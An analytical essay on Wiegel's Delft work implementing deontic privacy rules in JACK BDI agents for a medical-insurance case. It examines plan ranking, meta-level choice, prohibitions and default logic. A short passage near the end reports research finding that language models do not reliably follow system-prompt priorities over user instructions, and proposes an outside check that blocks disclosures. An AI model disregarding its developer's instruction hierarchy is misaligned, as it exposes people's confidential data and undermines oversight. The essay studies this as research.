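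A second listing shows how the event might arise. A belief set stores the condition of each part of the body and raises a HealthChange event, through a method called "Unhealthy", whenever an entry changes, even if the change is that a diseased liver has recovered. It also records each condition only as true or false, so the plan has no number to compare with 20. These listings are illustrations, and the program Wiegel ran was presumably more consistent, but each mismatch involves something a programmer had to add because the formula did not contain it.

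Unless a meta-level plan chooses among competing plans, the agent cannot ignore this duty, which Wiegel considers an advantage for protecting privacy. But the agent can still fail to fulfill it, for instance when the network goes down. The library system that Meyer and colleagues described could record an overdue book as a violation. In the insurance program, the duty exists only as a plan, so if the plan breaks off, there is no record that the duty is unfulfilled. JACK can keep a goal event active until some plan succeeds, which helps if the agent notices the failure. An insurer that wanted a report of all overdue notifications would have to store the duties separately.

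### A request for medical data

Wiegel lists the names of the insurance program's plans and events. This list and his description of the sphere check are enough to reconstruct what happens when the medical underwriter needs Drostel's questionnaire.

1. An event in the underwriter's agent calls for the questionnaire, and the agent chooses its plan for requesting information.
2. The plan sends a message to the agent in charge of the questionnaire. The message identifies the item, the person asking and the purpose, which is the decision on the application.
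3. The receiving agent has one plan for granting such requests and another for denying them. Both pass the relevance test, because both handle this type of event.
4. The context condition of the granting plan compares the stated purpose with the questionnaire's sphere label, and they match. It also looks up the underwriter's role in the role-rights table, which gives underwriters the right to use medical data.
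5. The granting plan sends the data. The underwriter's agent runs its plan for updating knowledge and adds them to its belief set.

If someone in the policy-making department sends the same request, the purpose does not match the label, so the denying plan runs. The administrative employee's purpose does match, since she also works on the application, but her role has no right to use medical data.

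Step 2 is the weak point because the person making the request supplies the purpose. The program can verify that a request comes from an underwriter's account, but not what the underwriter will do with the questionnaire. An employee who intends to sell the data to a pharmaceutical firm will state the permitted purpose.

Another listing shows a patient's agent answering an insurer. The patient has a healthy heart, healthy lungs and a diseased liver, and the agent's plan sends the insurer only the condition of the lungs, "good". The plan fixes the recipient and the organ and has no context condition. The insurer receives a true answer but learns nothing about the liver. This may deceive the insurer, depending on what it asked, but the plan's answer does not depend on the question.

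### Missing entries and forgotten duties

A missing statement counts as false in a closed-world belief set but as unknown in an open-world one, so an open-world set has to record which statements are false as well as which are true.

Suppose nobody has recorded whether Drostel gave written consent. The granting plan requires "Drostel has consented" to be true, and the denying plan requires it to be false. In a closed-world set the missing statement counts as false, so the agent denies the request. In an open-world set it is neither true nor false, so neither plan applies and the underwriter gets no answer. The programmer can prevent this by writing the denying plan so that it runs unless the agent has a record of consent.

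The closed-world set gave the cautious result only because of how the entry was worded. If the entry instead read "Drostel has withdrawn his consent", the program would treat its absence as proof that he had not, and the agent would release the data.

Where Wiegel stores duties as entries, he uses an open-world set. He argues that a closed-world set would count as morally wrong everything the modeller forgot to list as morally good. That is correct for a list of permitted acts, but his belief set lists obligations, so under a closed-world assumption omissions would make the agent too permissive. If a duty OA is missing, such as a physician's duty to inform, a closed-world program concludes ¬OA, which means that the agent may leave A undone and stay silent. If a prohibition O¬A is missing, such as a ban on disclosure, the program concludes ¬O¬A, which is the definition of PA, so the agent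 may do A and disclose the information.

In an open-world set, the status of the act is unknown. If the programmer has specified how to handle an unknown status, the agent can refuse or ask a person.

Neither kind of belief set helps when the duty is written as a plan, as in the insurance program. If the programmer never writes the InformMedical plan, no belief set is missing an entry. When the patient's blood sugar rises, the event occurs but no plan responds to it, so the patient is not told.

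### Information agents

The Delft program has two basic types of agent. Moral agents represent people, and information agents represent the information itself. In most organizations a person or department decides who may see each file, but in the program an information agent is in charge of Drostel's questionnaire. Wiegel, van den Hoven and Lokhorst called the idea of information agents the main new ingredient of their approach when they published the insurance study as *Privacy, Deontic Epistemic Action Logic and Software Agents* (2005).

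An information agent's goals are to keep its data intact, give access to everyone who has a right to it, and notify everyone who has a right to be told. Wiegel compares the agent to the genetic code, which contains both information and the means of copying it.

He expects three benefits. All information agents come from one template, so they apply rights and duties consistently. They also have no conflicts of interest, whereas a human record keeper has interests besides privacy. Finally, they reduce administrative work. A human administrator may forget or lose access to some of the data when they are scattered over many networks, but an agent that belongs to the data can continue to apply the rules.

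This consistency also means that an error in the template affects every file. The conflict of interest remains, because an insurer that wants its staff to see more than they should can write that access into the template, and the information agents will grant it in every case.

The administrative saving depends on keeping the data and their agent together, which Wiegel recognizes as a technical challenge. In his listing, the patient's answer is sent as a bare value, "good". The recipient then has a copy with no information agent attached, and further use of that copy depends on the recipient's own plans. The data may keep their sphere label in the new belief set, but the label does not prevent the recipient from using or sharing them.

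Information agents also slow the system down, because a check that could have taken place inside one agent becomes an exchange of messages, possibly between different computers. Wiegel reports longer processing times and a heavier load on the processor, which caused no trouble in his experiment but might on a larger scale. *Downloads*, a page by JACK's maker, AOS, gives old benchmarks from ordinary PCs. Creating 100,000 agents took about 73 seconds, and sending 200,000 messages between agents in the same process took 2.7 seconds. At that rate, an insurer with 10,000 applications, each containing six items of data, could create the 60,000 agents it needs in about 44 seconds. But the benchmarks do not cover messages between different computers, where Wiegel expects the slowdown.

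Another objection is that information agents are too mechanical. It is sometimes kinder to hold something back or tell a white lie, and a program that follows rules cannot judge when. Wiegel blames ethicists for not describing the exceptions in enough detail. Once they do, he sees no reason why a programmer could not implement them. He adds that strictness is not necessarily bad. In his view, many lies told for someone's own good do no good, people often invent the justification for an exception afterwards, and applying moral rules somewhat more strictly might be better on balance.

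The claim about ethicists holds only if someone can write down the exceptions in advance. Wiegel is much less confident elsewhere in the thesis, where he finds present moral theories too fuzzy to implement fully and doubts that software can recognize which features of a situation matter morally.

His defence of strictness is more convincing for confidentiality, where a strict agent releases less information, than for the duty to inform. An agent that strictly follows the duty to inform tells a patient he has cancer as soon as the laboratory enters the result, before his physician has had a chance to talk to him.

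### Two triggers for one duty

According to Wiegel, moral reasoning about information starts only when somebody requests the information or the data change, which includes the addition of new data. He considers a possible third trigger, the discovery that someone holds a false belief, but classifies it as a change in data too, because it changes the discoverer's own belief that the other person believes only true things.

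This approach is strained, and time is harder to represent. Suppose Drostel's consent runs out at the end of December. On 1 January nobody requests anything and no entry about Drostel changes, yet the insurer is no longer permitted to question his physician. The program could treat today's date as data, which would change every day and trigger a check of every consent on file. DEAL has no operators for time, and Wiegel lists them among the topics for future research.

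JACK lets a plan respond to only one type of event. A physician's duty to inform may arise because the patient asks or because a test result has changed. The steps are the same in both cases, but Wiegel could not at first use a single plan for them. This restriction led him to ask whether the two situations also differ morally.

He concluded that they do. A patient who asks for a test result knows that there is one, so if nobody answers, he can ask again or complain. A patient whose data have changed may not know that the data exist, so he depends entirely on someone else to fulfill the duty. The imbalance is greater still if some of the people concerned know about the data and others do not. An applicant the insurer turns down will probably ask why, but he will not ask about an abnormal liver value that the laboratory found by chance.

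This difference also means that people complain when the plan for answering requests fails, but nobody notices when the plan for reporting changes fails. A tester should therefore spend more time on the reporting plan.

Lawmakers make the same distinction independently of JACK. The Hungarian rules on declarations of assets, for example, treat members of parliament and local representatives differently in this respect. Wiegel might never have raised the question on a platform where one plan can respond to several types of event.

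### What the translation loses

The greatest loss concerns whether an action succeeds. For the insurance case, Wiegel replaces the general operator STIT with two more specific ones, which he takes from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Inform means that an agent sees to it, by some action, that a group knows something. RequestThat means that an agent does something in order to get a group to intend something. Inform therefore requires the action to succeed, while RequestThat requires only an attempt.

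In the program, informing and requesting both become plans that send messages. This suits RequestThat. But Dr. Elby's agent completes its plan for informing Drostel as soon as the message is sent, even if he never opens it or doesn't understand the word "glucose". In either case, the duty as the formula states it remains unfulfilled. Wiegel's mapping describes the JACK counterpart of STIT as a plan "intending to change" a belief set or get an answer, which fairly describes an attempt. The agent could wait for an acknowledgment, but this would prove only that the message had arrived.

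The formula for the duty also refers to the patient's knowledge, K<sub>x</sub>, but none of the belief sets in the listings has a field for what another person knows, so Dr. Elby's agent cannot check whether Drostel has already heard his diagnosis. That does little harm, since he would only hear it twice. The omission does more harm in a case like the website log, where two files are harmless separately but identify the users when combined. To refuse the second file, an agent must track what the recipient already knows. The program also stores knowledge and belief together, so an agent that has stored a wrong diagnosis completes its plan by sending it.

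The program also does not work out the consequences of its acts. In the chapter on moral commands, the designer types the consequences of each act into a field, and the agent looks them up. Wiegel would prefer plans that assess their own effects, but he thinks this is at best partly possible when the designer does not know the circumstances. An agent that may not reveal that a patient has diabetes could therefore release his insulin prescription, unless someone had already entered that the prescription reveals the diabetes.

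### Is the logic useful for the implementation?

Wiegel concludes in his insurance chapter that implementing DEAL is possible. But in one of the short propositions he defended alongside his thesis, as Dutch doctoral candidates do, he argues that combinations of modal logics are excellent for modelling the moral behaviour one requires but of little use in implementing it. The two claims are compatible if he means only that every concept of DEAL has some counterpart in the code. The program represents duties as plans and knowledge as belief sets, but it does not reason in the logic.

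Wiegel left the logic out of the program for two reasons. The first is that the computation is difficult. Deciding whether a formula is valid in the usual modal logics of several agents is a PSPACE-complete problem, and in the worst cases the known methods take time that grows exponentially with the length of the formula. The second reason comes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who pointed out that people hardly use formal logic to decide how to act and doubted that robots need to. He thought logic was more useful to the designers who reason about the robots.

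The computational argument is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the worst case. Wiegel reports that the context conditions in his program usually contain one to four variables, and a theorem prover might handle formulas of that size easily. JACK may have been a more immediate obstacle. According to AOS, JACK normally runs all the agents in a process on a single thread, so they take turns, and it issues a warning when one step of a plan takes longer than about half a second. A programmer can work around this, but JACK is designed for short steps, not long proofs.

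In *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003) surveyed six languages in which an agent's specification is itself a runnable program. They trace one, AGENT-0, to modal and deontic logic, and another, IMPACT, includes deontic operators. Like Wiegel, they saw practical limits: they concluded that most executable logic-based languages were too inefficient, and too hard to scale up or connect to other software, for anything beyond simple prototypes.

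But Mascardi and colleagues also valued the prototypes, because a developer who can run a specification finds its mistakes early, even if the final product uses another language. Taken together, the Delft formulas both oblige Dr. Elby to tell Drostel his diagnosis and forbid her to do so. A program that ran the formulas could have exposed this contradiction. Writing the plans by hand could not expose it, because a programmer who knows the purpose of the rules codes the sensible version without noticing that the formula is different.

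That also counts against the claim that modal logic is excellent for modelling. A formula makes it possible to work out exactly what a rule implies, but someone still has to work it out. Wiegel preferred modal logic to defeasible logic, in which a rule can give way to an exception, partly because modal logic had better methods for deciding mechanically whether a formula is valid. But he used the logic only informally, so he had no use for those methods, and he had to handle exceptions in the software because the logic he chose didn't provide them.

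The proposition fairly describes what happened at Delft. The programmer used the formulas to determine who owes what to whom. The events, thresholds and purposes came from elsewhere, and most of the mistakes in the listings are in those parts. The Delft group never tried running the logic, however, so their work does not show that it is useless in an implementation.

### JACK today, and its alternatives

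JACK is still available. AOS's *JACK®* describes it as a "mature" environment that runs on anything from mobile phones to large servers. The company's downloads page has versions for academic and commercial customers and a support address. It also includes advice for Windows 95 and 98 and a copyright notice that ends in 2008.

AOS seems to have moved its development work to a successor, C-BDI. *Software Agent Platforms*, from AOS, calls C-BDI the latest generation and lists ethical and explainable AI among the problems it should address. A directory by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports that AOS builds its products on C-BDI and is developing a weed-control robot that combines BDI agents with deep learning. C-BDI's training and support materials are still in development, so JACK would be the better documented option for repeating the Delft experiment on AOS software.

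Jason is an open-source alternative, a BDI platform that also runs on Java. According to the release notes of Jason (2024), version 3.3 gives each agent a lightweight "virtual" thread, so thousands of agents can run at once. This would suit a design with an agent for every item of data. A plan in Jason consists of a triggering event, a context condition and a body of steps, so a programmer could translate InformMedical almost line by line. Each plan still has a single triggering event, so the duty to inform would again need two plans.

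## Choosing among conflicting duties with meta-level plans

How the Delft agents choose between conflicting duties determines whether they are more than implicit ethical agents. When several plans fit the same event, JACK lets the programmer write another plan that chooses among them.

### From one event to one plan

Agent Oriented Software's *JACK Intelligent Agents Agent Manual* (2005) sets out the procedure. When an insurer sends a question to a physician's agent, it works like this:

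1. The agent collects the plans that pass the relevance test and the context condition, with a separate copy for each person or item that fits.
2. It keeps only the copies with the highest rank.
3. If more than one copy is left, JACK creates a new event inside the agent, called PlanChoice.
4. A meta-level plan responds to PlanChoice. It goes through the candidates, reads the information attached to each, and names one.
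5. The agent runs the plan that the meta-level plan has named.

A meta-level plan is an ordinary plan in most respects. It can consult belief sets and send messages to get more information. In the manual's deliberately trivial example, one plan prints a greeting in English, another prints one in Swedish, and the meta-level plan picks the one whose language number matches the request.

Step 3 depends on the type of event. JACK has normal events and BDI events, and only BDI events can lead to a PlanChoice. Agent Oriented Software illustrates the difference with a goalkeeper in a simulated soccer game, who can jump left, jump right or stay in the centre when facing a penalty. If the penalty arrives as a normal message, the keeper always takes the option the programmer listed first. If it arrives as a BDI message, a meta-level plan can compare how well each option has worked before. Declaring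 the insurer's question as a normal message therefore prevents the agent from weighing its duties, even though the declaration does not mention them.

### Order, rank and reasoning

Wiegel lists three ways for an agent to choose among conflicting plans. Under *prominence*, the agent chooses the plan listed first in its definition. Under *precedence*, it chooses the plan with the highest explicit rank, regardless of listing order. JACK's ranks run from 0 to 9, with 5 as the default. The third way is explicit reasoning in a meta-level plan.

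Wiegel compares the first two to what the philosopher John Pollock called quick and inflexible modules. In *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995), Pollock argued that people could not survive if they reasoned about everything, so they have fast, specialized mechanisms for tasks such as catching a ball. Wiegel thinks people have similar mechanisms for morality, since most know without thinking that it is wrong to torture a helpless animal.

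The comparison is right about speed, but JACK reverses the relation between the modules and reasoning. In Pollock's account, explicit reasoning can overrule a quick module when there is time. Someone who flinches at a ball on a cinema screen can reason that it is only a film and sit still. In JACK, the ranks take effect first, and a lower-ranked plan is not available to a meta-level plan until all the higher-ranked ones have failed. An agent can therefore weigh two duties only if the programmer has given them the same rank.

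However, precedence is more flexible than the comparison suggests. JACK computes the rank separately for each instance of a plan and can look it up in a belief set. In one of the manual's examples, an event carries the tag "important", "normal" or "background", and a belief set maps these tags to ranks 8, 5 and 3. A physician's agent could use the same technique to rank the duty to correct a falsehood by how serious the falsehood is. This would allow some modest weighing without a meta-level plan, although someone would still have to assign the tags.

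### Dr. Elby and the false questionnaire

Suppose Drostel has applied for life insurance and has agreed to let his attending physician, Dr. Elby, answer a question about his heart. The insurer's physician asks about Drostel's heart and liver, but the consent does not cover the liver. The request includes a copy of the questionnaire, where Drostel states that he has never smoked. Dr. Elby's records show that Drostel smoked for twenty years.

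This case combines two situations from Wiegel's list of things that can go wrong with an application. The plans below are an illustration, not Delft code.

- *AnswerWithinConsent* sends the information about the heart and leaves out the liver. Its context condition is that the consent covers at least one of the questions.
- *Refuse* returns the whole request and asks for one that matches the consent. Its condition is that at least one question falls outside the consent.
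- *CorrectFalsehood* tells the insurer that Drostel smoked. Its condition is that the physician's records contradict the questionnaire.

All three conditions are true, so all three plans are candidates.

If the plans have equal ranks and there is no meta-level plan, the agent chooses by prominence, the order in which its definition lists the plans. In the order above, it answers the question about the heart. If Refuse comes first, it refuses. If a colleague adds CorrectFalsehood at the top of the list a year later, perhaps without noticing that this is a moral decision, the agent starts reporting patients to their insurers.

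Even reorganizing the code can change which plan the agent chooses. JACK programmers can group plans into reusable modules called capabilities, and plans inside a capability take priority over plans that the agent lists directly. Moving CorrectFalsehood into a capability for checking data quality therefore puts it ahead of the other two plans.

**Precedence.** With explicit ranks, the order of the list no longer matters. Here are two possible rankings:

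| Plan | Confidentiality first | Truth first |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerWithinConsent | 8 | 6 |
| Refuse | 7 | 4 |
| CorrectFalsehood | 2 | 8 |
| **What the insurer learns** | the state of Drostel's heart | that Drostel smoked |

Ranks are an improvement because a manager can read them and object to them. But they apply to every patient alike. Under the second ranking, the agent would report a patient who once smoked a single cigarette, if his file recorded it.

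The second ranking also has the odd result that the agent reports the smoking but never answers the question about the heart, although it has consent to do so. Dr. Elby could do both, because reporting the smoking conflicts with keeping it confidential, not with answering the question about the heart. But JACK treats all the plans for an event as alternatives, so the agent runs only one plan for the request.

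JACK also has a type of event for which the agent runs every top-ranked plan. With this type of event, if the three plans had equal ranks, the agent would answer the question about the heart, refuse the whole request and report the smoking. To get a sensible combination, the programmer has to write it as a separate plan, such as AnswerAndCorrect. Three duties that are compatible in every combination would need seven plans, and ten would need 1,023.

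**Explicit reasoning.** Now suppose the ranks are equal and a meta-level plan makes the choice:

```
meta-level plan ChooseReply
    chooses for:   a request from an insurer
    steps:         ask the patient whether the insurer may have the correction
                   if he agrees, choose CorrectFalsehood
                   otherwise, if the reply form says that the questionnaire
                       is correct, choose Refuse
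                   otherwise choose AnswerWithinConsent
```

If Drostel agrees, the insurer learns the truth with his consent. If he does not, the choice depends on the insurer's reply form. If the form includes a statement for the physician to sign that she knows of nothing that contradicts the questionnaire, the agent refuses, because Dr. Elby cannot sign it honestly. Otherwise, the agent answers the question about the heart and is silent about the rest. The same meta-level plan can therefore lead to three different acts, depending on facts that the two fixed rankings leave out.

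An insurer that knows how the agent works can infer from a refusal that the questionnaire is false, because the agent would have completed the form for a truthful patient. To prevent this, the agent would have to refuse every form that contains the statement, whether or not the patient has lied.

### When the preferred plan fails

Wiegel describes prominence as running the first plan and, if it fails, the next. By default, JACK does this only for goal events. If a message event's plan fails, the agent does not try another unless the programmer has switched on retrying.

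Retrying makes sense for the manual's example goal of landing an aeroplane, where the pilot should try everything before giving up. It can be dangerous when the first plan protects somebody. Suppose that replying to the insurer is a goal, that Refuse ranks highest, and that CorrectFalsehood is the only other candidate because Drostel's consent has expired. Refuse fails because its letter needs the insurer's case number, which is missing. JACK then excludes Refuse and tries CorrectFalsehood, which does not need the number. As a result, a clerical error leads to the insurer learning that Drostel smoked. JACK also counts the goal as achieved, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

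A meta-level plan would not have helped, because PlanChoice does not arise when only one candidate is left. Even with several candidates, a meta-level plan has no simple way to reject them all. If it fails without naming a plan, JACK either takes the first candidate or picks one at random. The programmer therefore needs to include a harmless option among the candidates, such as passing the request to Dr. Elby in person.

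A better remedy is to make Drostel's agreement part of CorrectFalsehood's context condition. The plan would then never be a candidate without his agreement, even if every other plan failed. Ranking can't guarantee this, because it only sets the order in which plans are tried. But the programmer then settles the conflict between truth and privacy in advance, instead of leaving the agent to weigh the two.

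An agent may also fail to fulfill a duty owed to several people. As the previous section explained, an agent that must inform three people has three copies of its plan and may stop after the first success. The event type that runs every top-ranked plan only partly solves this problem. JACK ranks each copy separately, so if the patient's copy has rank 8 and the other two have rank 5, only the patient is informed. By default, this event type also ignores failures and counts the event as successful even if no message got through. The programmer can set it to run all the plans and then report a failure if any of them failed, which is what a duty to several people requires.

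The copies also distort random choice. Suppose a patient's test result changes, and the agent has one plan to protect the patient's privacy and three copies of a plan to disclose the result, one for each possible recipient. If JACK picks among these four options with equal probability, the agent discloses the result three times out of four. With nineteen possible recipients, that rises to 95 percent. The agent becomes more likely to break a confidence as more people could hear it, but a privacy rule should do the opposite.

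### What the Delft agents actually did

Wiegel's published example of a conflict begins with a change in someone's medical data. Two plans respond to it, ObligationToInform and ProtectPrivacy, and a diagram shows a third plan, for meta-level moral reasoning, that decides between them. But according to a footnote, the third plan is empty in the example because the purpose was to decide by prominence and precedence, so the choice depended only on the order of the list and the ranks.

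In Wiegel's list of the program's plans, ProtectPrivacy comes directly before ObligationToInform. If the agent's definition listed them in the same order and their ranks were equal, the agent would always choose to protect privacy, and swapping the two lines would make it choose to inform instead.

Wiegel nevertheless claims that with meta-level reasoning "the full moral reasoning spectrum can be supported". This is true in the sense that a meta-level plan can contain any Java code, so it can implement any programmable method of choosing, but the same is true of any general-purpose programming language. If the claim means that the Delft agents could reason through the full range of moral conflicts, an example with an empty plan cannot support it. Wiegel also reports that the experiments offered meta-level reasoning at three levels of sophistication, but the example demonstrates only the two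 simpler ones.

Filling in the empty plan would be hard, partly because moral theories are, as Wiegel says elsewhere, still too fuzzy. Another difficulty is that a meta-level plan can only choose among plans that already exist. A tactful physician might suggest that Drostel correct the questionnaire himself, but her agent cannot suggest this unless a programmer has written a plan for it. The agent also needs information for comparing plans. The standard information that JACK attaches to a plan is its rank, and AOS warns that programmers who want to choose explicitly will invariably need more. They have to define this information themselves, and most of the moral thinking goes into deciding what it should be.

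By default, a JACK agent also keeps no record of the duty it overrides, because it simply does not run the losing plan. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that a duty which gives way to a more urgent one can still leave something owed, such as an explanation or compensation. If Dr. Elby keeps quiet about the smoking, she might still owe Drostel a warning that the insurer could refuse to pay when it finds out. A programmer could store the overridden duty in a belief set and write further plans to deal with it, but the Delft example does not do this.

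An explicit ethical agent is also supposed to give some account of its judgments. An agent that chooses by rank can report that 8 is higher than 5, but it cannot explain why privacy has the higher number. The published evidence suggests that the Delft agents did no moral reasoning, although their architecture could accommodate it.

### How other agent languages choose

Like JACK, the Jadex platform relies on order and rank to choose among plans. According to Active Components' *Chapter 9. Plans*, each plan has a priority number, which is 0 by default. Among plans of equal priority, the agent picks the first one listed or, if the programmer prefers, one at random. A Jadex version of Dr. Elby's agent would therefore be just as sensitive to someone pasting a plan at the top of a file.

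Leask and Logan observe in *Programming Deliberation Strategies in Meta-APL* that languages for BDI agents typically have one built-in deliberation strategy, perhaps with a few adjustable settings. Their language, meta-APL, lets the programmer write the strategy as well as the plans. This could help with the missing case number, because a programmer could write a strategy that never replaces a failed refusal with a disclosure.

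An agent can also make the less urgent duty wait. ConGolog, one of the languages Mascardi and colleagues surveyed, can run several programs concurrently with different priorities. The lower-priority program continues when the higher-priority one has finished or cannot proceed. This suits duties that compete only for time, such as answering two insurers on the same afternoon. It would not help Dr. Elby, since reporting the smoking an hour later would still breach confidence. It could even repeat the earlier failure, because the disclosure would run if the refusal got stuck.

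### Obligations, desires and sanctions

Wiegel treats norms as a kind of desire, or at least as on a par with desires. He bases this on work by Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and others, who added obligations to the BDI model, although their architecture keeps obligations separate from desires. He describes their approach as more formal than his and closer to decision theory.

In *The BOID Architecture* (2001), Broersen, Dastani and colleagues give an agent separate sets of if-then rules for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. In one of their examples, a researcher intends to go to a conference. She ought to take a cheap room and would like one near the venue, but she believes that no room near the venue is cheap. The agent applies the rules in order of priority and skips any rule that would contradict what it has already accepted. Beliefs come first to prevent wishful thinking, in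 which the agent would accept that a cheap room nearby exists. The agent then settles on a cheap room far away if obligations come before desires, or an expensive room nearby if desires come before obligations.

An insurer could use this ordering to specify once that no wish to sell policies may outrank a duty of confidentiality. In the Delft design, duties and wishes are both ranked plans, so one wrong rank could put a sales target ahead of a patient's privacy.

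BOID also lets the agent accept all conclusions that are compatible with one another. Dr. Elby's agent could answer the question about the heart and withhold the information about the liver without a special plan for the combination. But telling the truth and protecting privacy are both obligations, so ranking obligations above desires does not settle which of the two takes priority. The designer has to rank the individual obligations, which requires the same moral decision as choosing ranks in JACK.

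Natasha Alechina, Dastani and Brian Logan presented the language N-2APL in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (2012). It gives goals and obligations priorities and deadlines, and attaches sanctions to violations. The agent looks for a set of plans that will achieve its most important goals and obligations on time while respecting its most important prohibitions. It does not have to choose between two duties if it can fulfill both before their deadlines. It may also break a norm and accept the sanction, for instance if obeying would make a more important goal unattainable.

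Deadlines would improve the insurance program, since a physician with a week to reply has time to ask Drostel first. Sanctions are more troubling for information rights, because if the agent compares the importance of a goal with the cost of a fine, a profitable enough breach of privacy becomes the rational choice. The designer can avoid this by giving confidentiality a very high priority, but then the fine is irrelevant because the priority already protects the patient.

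### Duties as defaults

Standard deontic logic cannot represent Dr. Elby's conflict without contradiction. The philosopher John Horty has developed an alternative based on default logic, most fully in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). A default is a rule that one may follow unless something blocks it. Default logic is one of the defeasible logics, which Wiegel considered but did not adopt.

Let S stand for "Dr. Elby reports the smoking". The facts are that Drostel has not consented to the report and that his questionnaire is false. There are two defaults:

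d<sub>1</sub>: if the patient has not consented, then ¬S

d<sub>2</sub>: if the questionnaire is false, then S

1. Both defaults apply, because the facts satisfy both conditions.
2. If the agent accepts d<sub>1</sub>, it concludes ¬S, which blocks d<sub>2</sub>.
3. If it accepts d<sub>2</sub> instead, it concludes S, which blocks d<sub>1</sub>.
4. There are therefore two acceptable sets of conclusions, one containing ¬S and the other containing S.

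Horty discusses two ways of deriving duties from these sets. In the first, something is a duty if at least one set supports it. Dr. Elby then has a duty to report the smoking and a duty not to, so OS and O¬S are both true. The rest of the logic still works, because no single set contains both S and ¬S, and so O(S ∧ ¬S) does not follow. In the second, something is a duty only if every set supports it. Dr. Elby then has only the trivial duty to either report the smoking or not. The first reading describes her predicament better, but a program that has to send a reply cannot act on either.

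If d<sub>1</sub> has priority over d<sub>2</sub>, the agent can no longer accept d<sub>2</sub>, and the only remaining conclusion is that she should not report the smoking.

So far this resembles precedence in JACK, but Horty also allows defaults about the priorities themselves. For example, one default could say that confidentiality normally outranks correcting a falsehood, and a stronger one could reverse that order if a court demands the information. The agent could then derive the ranking from the circumstances and cite the court order as its reason. This is much closer to explicit moral reasoning than an empty plan is, and a programmer could fill such a plan with rules of this kind. Still, the logic cannot establish that a court order is a good enough reason to break a confidence, so a person has to decide that and write the default.

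### Agents built on language models

A developer who builds an agent on a large language model can state duties and their priorities in ordinary language, without writing a plan for each. The model can also propose an act that nobody coded, such as suggesting that Drostel correct the form himself. But the model may not follow the priorities.

In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng and colleagues gave six language models conflicting instructions, one in the developer's system prompt, which is supposed to take priority, and the other in the user's message. The models did not consistently follow the system prompt, even when the conflict was only about the format of the answer. They tended to favour certain kinds of instruction regardless of which one was supposed to take priority.

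Newer models may do better, and a conflict over formatting is not a moral conflict. But JACK always puts a plan with rank 8 before a plan with rank 5, whereas a developer has to measure how reliably a language model follows a stated ranking. To guarantee Drostel's confidentiality, an insurer would need a separate check on outgoing messages that could block a disclosure regardless of the model's output.

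## Prohibitions, and recognizing which acts break them

An agent can fulfill a duty to inform by running a plan that informs somebody, but it has no such plan to run for a duty not to disclose. Wiegel devotes a chapter of his thesis to this difference, using two simple-sounding commands, "do not kill" and "do not lie".

He starts from a chain that leads from duty to action:

B<sub>a</sub> O¬A → Des<sub>a</sub> ¬A → Int<sub>a</sub> ¬A

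If an agent believes that A ought not to happen, then it desires that A not happen, and so intends that A not happen. In JACK, an intention is a plan that the agent has chosen. To form this intention, the agent therefore needs a plan for A not to happen, and if A is a killing, it is unclear what such a plan would contain.

### Three ways to code "do not kill"

Nobody can say what steps a plan for not killing would contain, so programmers can't implement a prohibition on killing in the most direct way, by writing such a plan and ranking it above the others. An agent that is drinking coffee or filing a form is not killing anyone, so either no plan counts as "not killing" or nearly every plan does.

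This approach also permits too much. An agent may do anything that no duty forbids, so if duties exist only as plans, it is permitted to shoot people unless its programmer has written a plan for not shooting them.

A programmer could instead list the forbidden acts, such as shooting, strangling and poisoning. Wiegel objects that the list has no end, which matters more for a prohibition than for a duty to act. There are also countless ways to save a life, but an agent needs only one that works. An agent that recognizes ninety-nine out of a hundred ways of killing can still kill in the hundredth way. Likewise, a physician's agent that blocks disclosures by letter, phone and email fails to keep a diagnosis private if it also appears in a shared calendar.

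Wiegel then moves the prohibition into the context conditions of the other plans. Every plan that could kill somebody gets a condition that checks the stored obligations and their exceptions, and is false if running the plan would be a breach. This removes the need for a separate plan for not killing. However, the rule is now spread across the plans, so a programmer who adds a plan and forgets the condition creates an exception without noticing.

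A plan that fails its context condition also never reaches the meta-level plan. That protected Drostel in the case of the false questionnaire, but it is a drawback when a breach might be justified, such as when a court has demanded the information. While writing each plan, the programmer has to foresee such justifications, which depend on the moral system the agent will work in. Wiegel thinks programmers can do this in a limited domain such as a hospital, where values change slowly.

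His last version combines the two ideas. Each plan includes a description of the state it may bring about, and its context condition checks that state against a list of forbidden states loaded from a configuration file. The prohibition is again in one place, and a single entry, "the marketing staff know an applicant's diagnosis", covers letters, phone calls and calendars. Plans that the list does not exclude go on to the meta-level plan as usual.

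The agent must now predict outcomes correctly, which the Delft program cannot do by itself. Without those predictions, the agent can't rule out any plan in advance, and the programmer again has to write a plan for not killing.

Wiegel mentions a JACK statement, @determine, that finds the conditions under which a goal can succeed, and he regards it as an equivalent of thinking before acting. But the agent needs to know more than whether a goal will succeed. A plan to send colleagues the week's appointments can succeed and also reveal that Drostel is seeing a cardiologist.

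### Acts or outcomes

Wiegel concludes from these attempts that negative moral commands are about the outcomes of actions, although they seem to be about the actions themselves. "Killing", for example, covers every act that leaves somebody dead, whatever movements it involves.

He is right about the word, but forbidding an outcome is different from forbidding someone to bring it about. DEAL can express the difference. Let D again stand for "Drostel has diabetes", e for Dr. Elby and z for some outsider:

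F K<sub>z</sub> D

F[e STIT: K<sub>z</sub> D]

The upper formula means that z ought not to know about the diabetes, whoever tells him. The lower one only forbids Dr. Elby from bringing it about that z knows.

Forbidding an act and forbidding a state can lead to different decisions when one breach would prevent several others. Suppose a thief has copied five patients' files and will publish them unless Dr. Elby gives him Drostel's. An agent that checks expected outcomes against a list of forbidden states finds that refusing and handing over the file both lead to a forbidden state, so it excludes both plans. If the programmer tells it to minimize the number of breaches, it hands over Drostel's file.

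Many philosophers think that some duties forbid an act regardless of its results. Immanuel Kant argued in 1797 that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick called such duties side constraints, which limit what a person may do rather than set a goal of minimizing violations. Under a side constraint, Dr. Elby must refuse the thief, even though more patients will suffer.

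The STIT formula gives the same answer. The thief publishes the five files, and in STIT theory one agent cannot see to it that another agent sees to something. Dr. Elby therefore breaks no duty of her own by refusing. The list of forbidden states omits who brings a state about, so it cannot make this distinction.

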